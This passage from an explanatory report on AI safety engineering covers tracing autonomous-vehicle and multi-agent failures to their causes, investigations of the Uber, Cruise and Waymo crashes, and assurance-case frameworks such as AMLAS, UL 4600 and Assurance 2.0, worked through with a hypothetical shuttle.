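- It searches for the smallest change to the surroundings that prevents the accident, such as moving or removing a vehicle.
- It compares the messages in the two runs to find the first software module whose output diverged.
- It restores the original surroundings and searches that module's settings for the smallest change that prevents the accident.

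The altered car must behave almost as it did before the accident. Otherwise, the program could always prevent the accident by keeping the car parked.

In one case, a car suddenly stopped in a roundabout because its neural network gave a red truck about a 20% chance of being a reason to brake, and its software braked at anything above 10%. The program used to trace the failure identified the truck as the trigger and the 10% threshold as the faulty setting.

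Feng and colleagues tested the program on 144 simulated accidents of 12 types. Apollo has 1,114 settings, and comparing the runs reduced the number to search by 86% on average. Without that step, the search found nothing in 12 hours. The program found a trigger for every type of accident, but no faulty setting for two types. In those two, the software lacked a needed function, such as a way to avoid a vehicle coming from the side. The program also needs software with separate modules. For a single network that turns images directly into steering, it could find the red truck but no cause inside the car.

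Changing a setting can prevent an accident even when that setting wasn't at fault. In another case, the car stopped for a traffic light that applied to a different road, and the program prevented the stop by raising the braking threshold from 10% to 90%. But the network had misjudged which light applied to the car, and with a 90% threshold the car might also ignore some lights that do apply. Feng and colleagues tested their changes on 200 slightly altered versions of the original runs, and the cars completed more of them than before. These runs resemble the accidents, so they are weak evidence about ordinary driving. The program's output is probably best treated as a starting point for investigation, and Feng and colleagues also expect a person to work out why the setting mattered.

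### Teams of language models

Tracing a failure to one component ought to be easier when the components communicate in plain language. In some systems, several agents built on language models divide up a task. One plans, another searches the web, and another writes code. Engineers can read every message the agents exchange.

In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 failed runs from three such systems. Experts marked the responsible component and the decisive step in each failure. Chen and colleagues then asked language models to identify both. The table gives average results for an agent that could search the logs.

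| What the agent had | Correct component | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Complete logs | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Complete logs and the ability to rerun the system | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Complete logs, but not the right answer to the task | 59.1% | 26.1% |

Complete logs helped much more than reruns. A log of outputs alone omits the instructions and messages each component was responding to. This is a strong reason to record the shuttle's camera images as well as the boxes.

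The last row is the closest these experiments come to Meyer's problem, because engineers investigating a real failure may not know what the system should have answered. In the other rows, the agent had the correct answer. Without it, the agent named the right step about four percentage points less often.

Chen and colleagues define the decisive step as the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. If one agent invents a fact and a fact-checking agent misses it, they attribute the failure to the checker, because the system could have recovered until then. Sun and colleagues' program instead starts with prediction and examines later modules only if the prediction was sound. Suppose the shuttle's detector misses a woman and its guard then fails to brake. Chen's rule would attribute the failure to the guard, while Sun's approach would attribute it to the detector. Neither rule is wrong,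 but the choice matters to a manufacturer that buys its guard from another company, because it affects which company's component is found at fault.

Human experts also disagree about what went wrong. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently examined 289 runs and differed on which step caused the failure in up to about 60% of cases. They often had different ideas of what a good run would look like. One expected the agents to search the web first, while another thought it acceptable to begin by writing code.

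In and colleagues therefore argue that language models only seemed bad at attribution because earlier tests accepted a single answer. When they let the models answer several times and compared the answers with all three experts' views, the match was much better. Some of that improvement must come from the more lenient test, since a model with several attempts and several acceptable answers will match more often. Their objection still applies to the 30% in the table above, because Chen's experts settled their disagreements by discussion and kept one answer for each run. In's group instead ranks the steps by how many experts marked them, so engineers can see both where to start and where the experts disagreed.

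### Real investigations

Investigators of accidents on public roads have worse evidence than any of these researchers had. They can't repeat the crash 100 times with the same software without the manufacturer's help, and they aren't looking for a known fault that someone inserted.

*Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?* (Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, 2018) was an early large-scale attempt at attribution. It used the disengagement reports that companies had to file in California when a test car left autonomous mode. The reports covered 144 cars, 1.1 million miles and 5,328 disengagements between 2014 and 2017. The study attributed 64% of the disengagements primarily to the machine-learning systems for perception and for decision and control.

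The companies had usually recorded a line or two of text, in words they chose themselves. Waymo, for instance, used phrases such as "perception discrepancy". Banerjee and colleagues inferred the causes by sorting these phrases into categories with a language-processing program. The 64% therefore summarizes the companies' own explanations, and it describes cars that are long out of date. The reports also couldn't show whether anything bad would have happened if the driver hadn't taken over. Google had tried to answer that for its own cars by replaying 69 such events from 2014 and 2015 in a simulator without the driver's intervention. It reported that the car would have touched something in 13 of them, including traffic cones in two.

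#### Tempe, 2018

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) had much better records of the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a dark road. Its 2019 report reconstructs the car's perception almost tenth by tenth of a second. Each time the software reclassified her, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. Its designers hadn't allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed a one-second delay before braking to avoid reacting to false alarms. The operator behind the wheel had been looking at her phone.

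The investigators also had the results of several counterfactual tests. Volvo, which built the car, simulated 20 variations of the crash with its own emergency braking turned on. That system had been switched off while Uber's software drove. The simulated car avoided Herzberg in 17 of the variations and slowed to less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. Uber ran a later version of its software on the recorded sensor data and reported that the car would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

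As with the shuttle's detector and brakes, each of these changes alone seems to account for most of the risk. The NTSB still had to state a probable cause, and it named the operator's failure to monitor the road, which it attributed to distraction by her phone. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's inadequate safety procedures and oversight of its operators, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The software's errors appear in the report's findings but not in its statement of probable cause, so anyone who read only that statement could conclude that the AI had worked properly.

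The replays don't fully show how much the AI contributed to the crash. Volvo's simulation and Uber's rerun each changed many things at once, so they don't separate the effect of the changing labels from the effects of the lost positions or the one-second delay. Someone chose the delay; it wasn't learned from data. But they probably chose it because the perception system raised too many false alarms, so even the delay's part in the crash may trace back indirectly to the AI.

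The criminal case concerned only the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Prosecutors had decided in 2019 that there was no basis for charging Uber.

#### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about six metres.

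Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to analyse the car's records. Exponent found that the software had mistaken a frontal collision for a side collision, and that it was programmed to pull over after a side collision instead of staying where it was. One of the car's cameras showed the woman's legs throughout. The software briefly detected them but never classified or tracked them as part of a person. Exponent also inferred that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and wouldn't have driven on without checking.

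In this case, the counterfactual test is fairly persuasive evidence that the software caused the dragging. Cruise changed how its software responded to collisions, recalled 950 cars, and reported that a car with the new software would have stayed where it was. The test doesn't show how much of the woman's injuries came from the human driver's car, the Cruise car's first impact, or the dragging. A replay in a driving simulator can't show this either, because that would require a model of her body as well as of the street.

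The case also shows how much attribution depends on who releases the records. Cruise's first written reports to the regulator NHTSA left out the dragging, so an investigator who relied on them would have had an incomplete account of the accident. In 2024 the company admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report.

#### Waymo, 2025 and 2026

In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a video showed a driverless Waymo car going around a school bus in Atlanta while the bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo said the car had approached from an angle at which it couldn't see the lights or the arm. If so, the failure was one of perception and perhaps unavoidable.

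But the school district in Austin, Texas, had cameras on its buses and counted 19 similar cases by late November. At least five happened after Waymo updated its software to deal with the problem. In December, Waymo recalled the software in more than 3,000 cars, and the NTSB opened its own investigation in January 2026.

An update meant to remove the supposed cause of a failure is a kind of counterfactual test on real streets. If the failure keeps happening, either the update didn't work or there was another cause. Investigators couldn't tell which from the bus videos, because the videos showed what the cars did but not whether the software had failed to recognise the lights or had recognised them and proceeded anyway. Investigators need the cars' internal logs to determine that.

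On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. The child had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV and suffered minor injuries. According to Waymo, the car detected the child as soon as they began to emerge and braked from about 17 miles per hour to less than 6 before contact. The company also said that, according to its model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 miles per hour.

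By that comparison, the AI reduced the harm. But when NHTSA opened its investigation, it asked whether the car had been careful enough, given that it was near a school at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles around. Waymo's comparison begins when the child appears, so it doesn't test the car's earlier choice of speed. A reference driver who had already slowed to 10 miles per hour might have stopped in time. Against that reference, the detector would still have worked correctly, and investigators would look for the cause in the software that chose the speed.

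## Frameworks that combine the evidence into one assurance argument

To decide whether the shuttle may run, the town needs to know how the pieces of evidence fit together. The detector's miss rate means little without the environment model, the guard's coverage depends on the detector, and an accident replay may cast doubt on all three. An assurance case combines this evidence into one argument. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) follows the standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026, which requires the case to be auditable and to state its assumptions.

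### Claims, argument steps and defeaters

A *claim* is a statement about the system or its surroundings that is either true or false. *Evidence* is a record of something people observed, such as a test report. An *argument step* is the reason some evidence, or a group of smaller claims, establishes a larger claim. Many engineers draw the argument as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, which calls claims "goals", argument steps "strategies" and evidence "solutions".

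Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, want these steps to be deductive, so that the larger claim must be true if the smaller ones are. Suppose the shuttle's engineers argue that the detector works in rain, in low sun and with umbrellas, and therefore works on the loop. That step isn't deductive, because some other condition could matter. To make it deductive, they have to add a *side claim* that no other condition matters, and find evidence for that too. Most of the difficulty was already in this side claim before it was stated, and writing it down makes it harder to overlook.

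A *defeater* is a reason to doubt the case. An undercutting defeater is a reason the evidence is inadequate, such as the engineers having tested last year's detector. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a recording in which the detector misses a woman for twelve frames. Bloomfield and Rushby want engineers to search for defeaters as systematically as they search for hazards, and to record how they dealt with each one. A separate team can also build a *countercase*, an argument that the top claim is false, which needs only one strong defeater to succeed.

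Building an assurance argument takes more work than following a checklist, which is roughly what older safety standards offer. Under those standards, engineers assign each safety function an integrity level and apply the measures listed for that level. Adler and Klaes give two reasons why this doesn't work for machine learning. First, the highest level allows a failure probability of 10^-5 to 10^-4 per demand, while trained classifiers typically get between one in 1,000 and one in ten common cases wrong. Second, the standards never specify how effective the listed software measures have to be, so nobody can work out an equivalent list for a neural network. Adler and Klaes therefore want engineers to argue, for each system, that the measures they chose are sufficient.

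### A fragment for the shuttle

The top claim in the shuttle's assurance case is that it touches a pedestrian on no more than one trip in 50,000 within its ODD (the numbers are again invented). Five subclaims support this claim.

| Subclaim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Contact with a pedestrian is the right failure criterion, and the town records every contact | Pressure strips on the shuttle, with human review | A woman jumps clear, falls and breaks her wrist without touching the shuttle |
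| The environment model doesn't understate dangerous scenarios, and the engineers have bounded the effect of missing ones | Frequency table with upper limits, reconstructed rare encounters | A new school opens beside the crossing |
| The error model reproduces the detector's long runs of misses | Frame-by-frame results for each group of pedestrians, staged scenes | Wheelchair users are hard to see, but nobody tested them separately |
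| The guard brakes for anything inside its envelope, and its coverage holds for this detector | Check of all 2.5 million combinations, joint tests with the detector | The engineers retrain the detector |
| Monitoring reveals changes that would falsify the other subclaims, and somebody then stops the service | Weekly counts by human annotators, a named officer | The officer has no authority to stop the service |

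The engineers also need a side claim that nothing else can cause contact. A parking brake that fails on a slope would make that claim false, even if all five subclaims were true.

They can derive the top claim from the subclaims using the earlier bound on the real risk per encounter, R_w ≤ c · R_m + d + e. The computed risk R_m, which includes the detector's errors and the guard, is 10^-6. Because the model is built to overstate the dangerous scenarios, c is close to 1. The 200 staged scenes limit the simulation error, d, to 1.2 × 10^-5, if everyday driving has ruled out unpredicted failures at ordinary crossings. The 40 reconstructed encounters limit the effect of missing scenarios, e, to 2.8 × 10^-5. The bound is therefore 4.1 × 10^-5 per encounter, which at about 4.2 encounters a trip is at most one contact in roughly 5,800 trips.

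The case therefore fails by a factor of almost nine. The simulation alone would have suggested one contact in more than 200,000 trips, which would have appeared to meet the limit easily. To support the claim, the engineers would need about 2,000 staged scenes and 500 reconstructed encounters, all without a failure. If the town has very many rare types of encounter, recording 500 of them would take about two and a half years. Without this evidence, the town has to accept a weaker claim or a slower shuttle.

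Even the claim "2,000 scenes without a failure" must be stated carefully because, as Bloomfield and Rushby point out, almost any system will eventually pass a given number of tests if failures along the way don't count. The engineers must claim that the shuttle passed 2,000 scenes in succession and that they left out no failures. They also need subclaims that the tests were scored correctly and that the tested software is the same as the deployed software.

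### How much a piece of evidence is worth

Evidence can agree with a claim and still be worthless, if it would have looked the same had the claim been false. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend comparing the probability of the evidence e when the claim c is true with its probability when c is false. One measure of this, due to Kemeny and Oppenheim, is:

K = [P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)]

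It is close to 1 for strong evidence, close to zero for weak evidence, and negative for evidence against the claim.

Suppose the claim is that the detector works in scenes with umbrellas, and the evidence is that a checker found no missed pedestrians in 300 such scenes. If the claim is true, the probability of this result is 0.98. If the claim is false and the checker is a second network trained on the same data, the probability is still 0.90, because both networks miss the same people. K is then about 0.04. If human annotators check the scenes instead, the probability of this result when the claim is false falls to 0.05, and K rises to 0.90.

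An engineer who was already 90% sure of the claim would be 91% sure after the network's check and 99% sure after the annotators'. Nearly all of the 91% is confidence the engineer had before the test. Bloomfield and Rushby don't usually want engineers to put numbers on these probabilities. They think much of the benefit comes from asking the question and answering "low", "medium" or "high".

### From a missed stop sign to a test in fog

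The University of York's AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems, covers the subclaims about the trained component. It has six stages, each with a template for its part of the argument. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, illustrate them with a car that has to obey stop signs:

- The hazard is that the car misses a sign and drives into a junction. Engineers decide how many missed signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable, for example by comparison with a careful and competent driver.
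- From the number of signs on the road, the camera's frame rate and the stopping distance, they derive a requirement for the detector. It must find and correctly locate a stop sign on the car's path in 95% of frames within 80 metres.
- They translate this into terms that suit machine learning. The detector's mean average precision, a score that combines missed objects, false detections and badly placed boxes, must be at least 0.90. It must stay there across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, light, damage and obscuration.
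- The data must include every viable combination of those conditions. When the engineers find too few images with heavy rain, they add synthetic ones.
- Testers who are independent of the developers add more and more fog to the test images until the score falls below 0.90. If that takes more fog than the car will normally meet, the detector passes.
- The engineers repeat the tests on the car's own computer, where a smaller software library stores the network's weights less precisely.

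The main strength of this chain is that an auditor can follow it in either direction, from the junction to the foggy image or back. It needs much more data than it seems to, because the listed conditions allow up to 1,728 combinations.

The links can be challenged, though, because a detector can meet the 95% requirement on average and still miss one sign behind a branch in every frame, just as the shuttle's detector can miss one woman ten times in a row. Another requirement in the example allows a false stop sign in just under 1% of frames. At the shuttle's 20 frames a second, that could produce a false sign about every five seconds, which other software would have to filter out.

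The translation into a single score also has a logical gap. To justify the threshold, Paterson and colleagues propose to show that boxes that fall below it also exceed the limit on distance errors. The argument needs the converse, that a detector that exceeds the distance limit also falls below the threshold. Otherwise a detector could reach 0.90 and still put signs in the wrong place. The example is only illustrative, but a search for defeaters should catch this kind of gap.

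AMLAS treats data as an encoding of the missing specification. Engineers write and justify requirements for the images and labels, including their relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. For the shuttle, somebody would still have to think of umbrellas and add them to the list of conditions. Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that defining precise safety metrics and justifying the data requirements from a safety perspective are still open problems.

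AMLAS also takes the safety requirements of the whole vehicle as given, and its companion SACE (Safety Assurance of autonomous systems in Complex Environments) is meant to supply them. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Assuring Autonomy International Programme launch new guidance* describes SACE as the first detailed process for building a safety case for a whole autonomous system. For the shuttle, SACE would cover, for example, what happens when snow starts halfway round the loop. York's later BIG argument (Balanced, Integrated and Grounded) extends the case to the social setting of the technology, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World-first comprehensive safety argument to assure AI*. It would cover the single remote helper who has to answer ten shuttles at once.

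### What other frameworks use in place of a specification

The main frameworks differ in scope and status:

| Framework | Scope | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AMLAS | A trained component | Guidance from 2021, journal article in 2025 |
| SACE | A whole autonomous system | Guidance from 2022 |
| Assurance 2.0 | Any system | Method proposed in 2020 |
| UL 4600 | Autonomous vehicles and similar products | Standard, third edition March 2023 |
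| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | Publicly available specification, December 2024 |
| US defence framework | Any military system with AI | Proposal, 2025 |
| SAE ARP 6983 | Trained components in aviation | In preparation in August 2023 |

Assurance 2.0 has no special rule for AI. When engineers can't complete a step, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that they add a side claim such as "something missing here" and leave it visibly unsupported. The shuttle's engineers could add one to their failure criterion, stating that contact with a pedestrian covers all the harm people care about, though the woman's broken wrist shows that it doesn't. This method stops the engineers from hiding the gap behind a long list of test results, but it doesn't provide the missing specification.

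Phil Koopman, the critic of aggregate crash dashboards, led the drafting of UL 4600, a standard from the American organisation UL. It requires a safety case but sets no limits on performance, so developers choose their own and defend them. Its most useful idea for a component that cannot be specified is the *safety performance indicator*, a measurement with a threshold that engineers attach to a claim in the case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false.

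The shuttle's environment model, for example, allows for up to 1,170 people a year, or about 22 a week, stepping out less than 8 metres ahead. If the annotators count 30 a week for two months, that part of the case has failed, even if the shuttle hasn't touched anyone. An ordinary performance figure, such as the share of smooth trips, might not have changed. The engineers can use the indicator without defining the detector's correct output for a single image. But they can only use it to test a claim that somebody wrote down, and a developer who sets a generous threshold will rarely exceed it.

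ISO/PAS 8800 fills a gap between two older standards for road vehicles, ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions, and ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise without a fault. Engineers derive requirements for the AI from the vehicle's safety requirements, set further requirements for the data, and argue that the remaining errors don't create unreasonable risk. They must also analyse the missing specification as a possible cause of error. A publicly available specification (PAS) has a lower status than a full international standard, and ISO uses the format where experience is still developing.

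The US defence framework, *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), is the least prescriptive. Every assurance case starts from the same top claim, that the system will achieve its intended outcomes within its defined scope and without unacceptable risk. This claim covers effectiveness as well as harm, so a shuttle that never left its depot would not satisfy it. Developers prepare the case, establish it through repeated assessment, and maintain it in service. The framework does not set an acceptable level of performance or risk, or a method for assessing either.

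Kapusta and colleagues call a system "assured" once the relevant stakeholders have enough confidence in the top claim and have accepted the case for it. Bloomfield and Rushby use a stricter definition, which requires good reasons to believe that harmful behaviour is absent or very rare. A persuasive but mistaken case could satisfy the first definition. The framework from Kapusta and colleagues at least requires developers to set out beforehand how stakeholders will review and accept the case, which makes it harder to change the standard to fit the result.

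Aviation engineers are still arguing about a more basic question, whether a machine learning model has a failure rate at all. In *Machine learning failure modes and failure rates* (2023), a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, Ganesh Pai reported that the American and European committees working on ARP 6983 disagreed about this. The document is meant to give guidance on developing and checking trained components, and its first issue covers only models that learn from labelled data before they enter service. The European regulator EASA accepted the idea of a failure rate for these models, which Pai thought contradicted its position that ordinary software has none. In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on its first proposed rules for AI in aviation.

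A trained network with fixed weights always gives the same output for the same image, so it does not fail at random as a worn bearing does. But the images arrive at random, so the shuttle's detector does have a failure rate in this town. A supplier could not quote a failure rate without specifying the environment.

Adler and Klaes's practical remedy for this is a modular case, in which the supplier guarantees a property of the component under stated assumptions and the manufacturer has to show that those assumptions hold. For example, if an infrared camera detects workers by their body heat, the supplier assumes that their clothes let enough heat through, and the factory may have to restrict what they wear. The town can't tell people to leave their umbrellas at home, so its shuttle needs a component whose guarantee doesn't assume that they will.

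### Residual uncertainty

Simon Burton, an automotive safety researcher who helped write ISO/PAS 8800, distinguishes the risk remaining in a system from the uncertainty remaining in the argument about it. The shuttle's true contact rate might be one in 100,000 trips, but the engineers can only show that it is below one in 5,800. They could reduce the risk with better brakes and the uncertainty by staging more scenes.

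Burton finds this uncertainty in three kinds of assertion. Engineers assert a context, for instance that the ODD describes the loop accurately. They assert that evidence is sound, for instance that the annotators labelled the umbrella scenes correctly. They also assert inferences, for instance that contacts will be rare because runs of missed frames are rare. Statistics can measure much of the doubt about the evidence, but they help little when the context leaves out the new school. Burton therefore wants engineers to use qualitative arguments alongside the numbers and to keep revising the whole case after release.

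With John McDermid, he developed this into an approach to regulation in a 2023 white paper for the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS. The approach aims to keep the risk acceptable despite the uncertainty, while working to reduce it, and includes criteria for deciding on deployment and continued operation. Such decisions can depend on the number of vehicles. One shuttle running in the town for three months makes 3,000 trips. At the upper limit of one contact in 5,800 trips, the expected number of contacts would be about 0.5. For ten shuttles running for a year, it would be about 21. The town might accept the trial but refuse the full service based on the same assurance case.

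The town would learn little about the contact rate directly from the trial. Even 3,000 trips without a contact would only show, at 95% confidence, that the rate is below one in 1,000, which is a weaker result than the engineers had already established. The trial would be useful because the shuttle would probably have about five encounters of previously unseen types, each of which could expose a defeater.

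Paterson and colleagues report a case of this from medicine. Developers had used AMLAS for a system that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer. Once the system was in use, they found a hazard missing from their original analysis, in which the system correctly classified a tissue sample as cancerous but marked too little of the tissue on its map. They went back to the first stage of AMLAS and reassessed the hazards.

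Revision can also weaken a case. If close step-outs exceed 22 a week and the engineers respond by raising the threshold to 35, nothing that happens on the street can count against their case. The town should probably require them to recalculate the top claim whenever they change a threshold, and to keep every earlier version of the case.

### Whether confidence can be a number

Graydon and Holloway examined 12 published methods for calculating numerical confidence in a whole assurance case. Five used Bayesian networks, five used Dempster–Shafer theory (which keeps ignorance separate from disbelief) or something similar, and two used other approaches. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, Graydon and Holloway changed the examples in the original papers and found that every method could give implausible results.

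For example, if a method averages the confidence in 20 subclaims, and the engineers are certain of 19 of them but know that the guard doesn't work, the average is still 95%.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that the calculation is much simpler if every step is deductive. The top claim is then true if all the subclaims are true. If the subclaims are also independent, confidence in the top claim is at least the product of the confidence in each subclaim. If a guard is broken, the product is zero. They also judge whether the argument is sound before calculating anything, so that a high number can't make up for a bad step.

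The product is often low. If the engineers are 95% confident in each of the shuttle's five subclaims and in the side claim, their confidence in the whole case is 0.95^6, or about 74%. To be 95% confident in the whole case, they would need more than 99% for each part. The product also assumes independence, which is doubtful because the same annotators supply evidence for several subclaims. Bloomfield and Rushby also give a more cautious rule, which adds the doubts. Six doubts of 5% total 30%, so confidence is at least 70% however the doubts are related, provided that the argument is deductive.

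Their reply deals with errors in how the numbers are combined, but not with errors in the numbers themselves. The 95% for the staged scenes comes from counting. The 95% for having chosen the right failure criterion would be somebody's opinion, and multiplying it by the other figures makes it look like a measurement. Bloomfield and Rushby seem to accept much of this. In most cases they advise against numerical estimates of how strongly evidence supports a claim, and they doubt that experts can supply the full probability distributions that a Bayesian network needs. They do think invented numbers can help engineers find weak points and decide where to work next. Suppose the engineers are only 60% confident in the environment model, which brings the total down to about 46%. Raising confidence in the guard from 95% to 99% would lift the total to 48%, while raising confidence in the environment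 model to 90% would lift it to 70%.

For the shuttle, the most defensible answer to the councillor is probably the bound of one trip in 5,800, along with the confidence level of each count it is based on and a list of the assumptions nobody has been able to quantify.

### Evidence that assurance cases help

Most of the evidence is examples of people managing to build a case. Paterson and colleagues list several for AMLAS. One team applied it to a system that recommends doses for patients with sepsis, and found that the hardest part was agreeing on what counted as unsafe treatment, which took clinicians, developers and safety engineers working together. Another team applied the whole method to a wildfire alarm, with missed fires and false alarms as the two main hazards. The example closest to the shuttle comes from Borg and colleagues, who are independent of the York group and built a case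 for an emergency brake that reacts to pedestrians. They also stressed the safety requirements, the context and the need to repeat the process.

These examples show that engineers can use the method and that it leads them to discuss the right questions early. They don't compare accidents in systems that have such a case with accidents in similar systems that don't. Paterson and colleagues are still evaluating AMLAS through further case studies. There is even less evidence for other guidance. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) provides reusable arguments for systems with trained components, but Paterson and colleagues object that such templates don't show developers how to connect the argument to their daily work. The Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a British professional network, issued assurance objectives for autonomous systems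 after several projects had tried earlier versions, but judged that the objectives were not yet "proven through use". Kapusta and colleagues offer no worked case and accept that their process needs more detail before anyone can apply it.

The best-known evidence about how safety cases fail comes from conventional engineering. In September 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review of 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case, completed the year before the accident, had missed the fire hazard. The people who prepared it had largely assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss. The review therefore supports the method, but it also shows that a completed safety case can be worse than none, because people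 stop looking for hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby's search for defeaters addresses this bias towards assuming safety, but they had not yet evaluated how well it works when they proposed it.

Developers of driverless vehicles use assurance arguments to decide on releases. Aurora, which makes driverless trucks, published the outline of its safety case in 2021. The top claim is that its vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads, supported by claims that they are proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving, resilient and trustworthy. In April 2025, the company declared the case complete for its first driverless route, between Dallas and Houston. In the same year, Waymo's researchers published criteria for approving a software release, including the predicted risk of collisions.

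Both companies have disclosed the structure of their reasoning but little of the evidence or the numerical limits. For example, an outsider can check that Aurora's argument includes a claim about fail-safe behaviour, but not whether the tests behind it would satisfy a critical reviewer. Waymo's crash record is much stronger evidence that its past releases were safe than anything it has published about its release criteria. A new manufacturer has no such record, so the town would have to ask for the complete assurance case, including the defeaters, and pay an independent reviewer to look for flaws in it.
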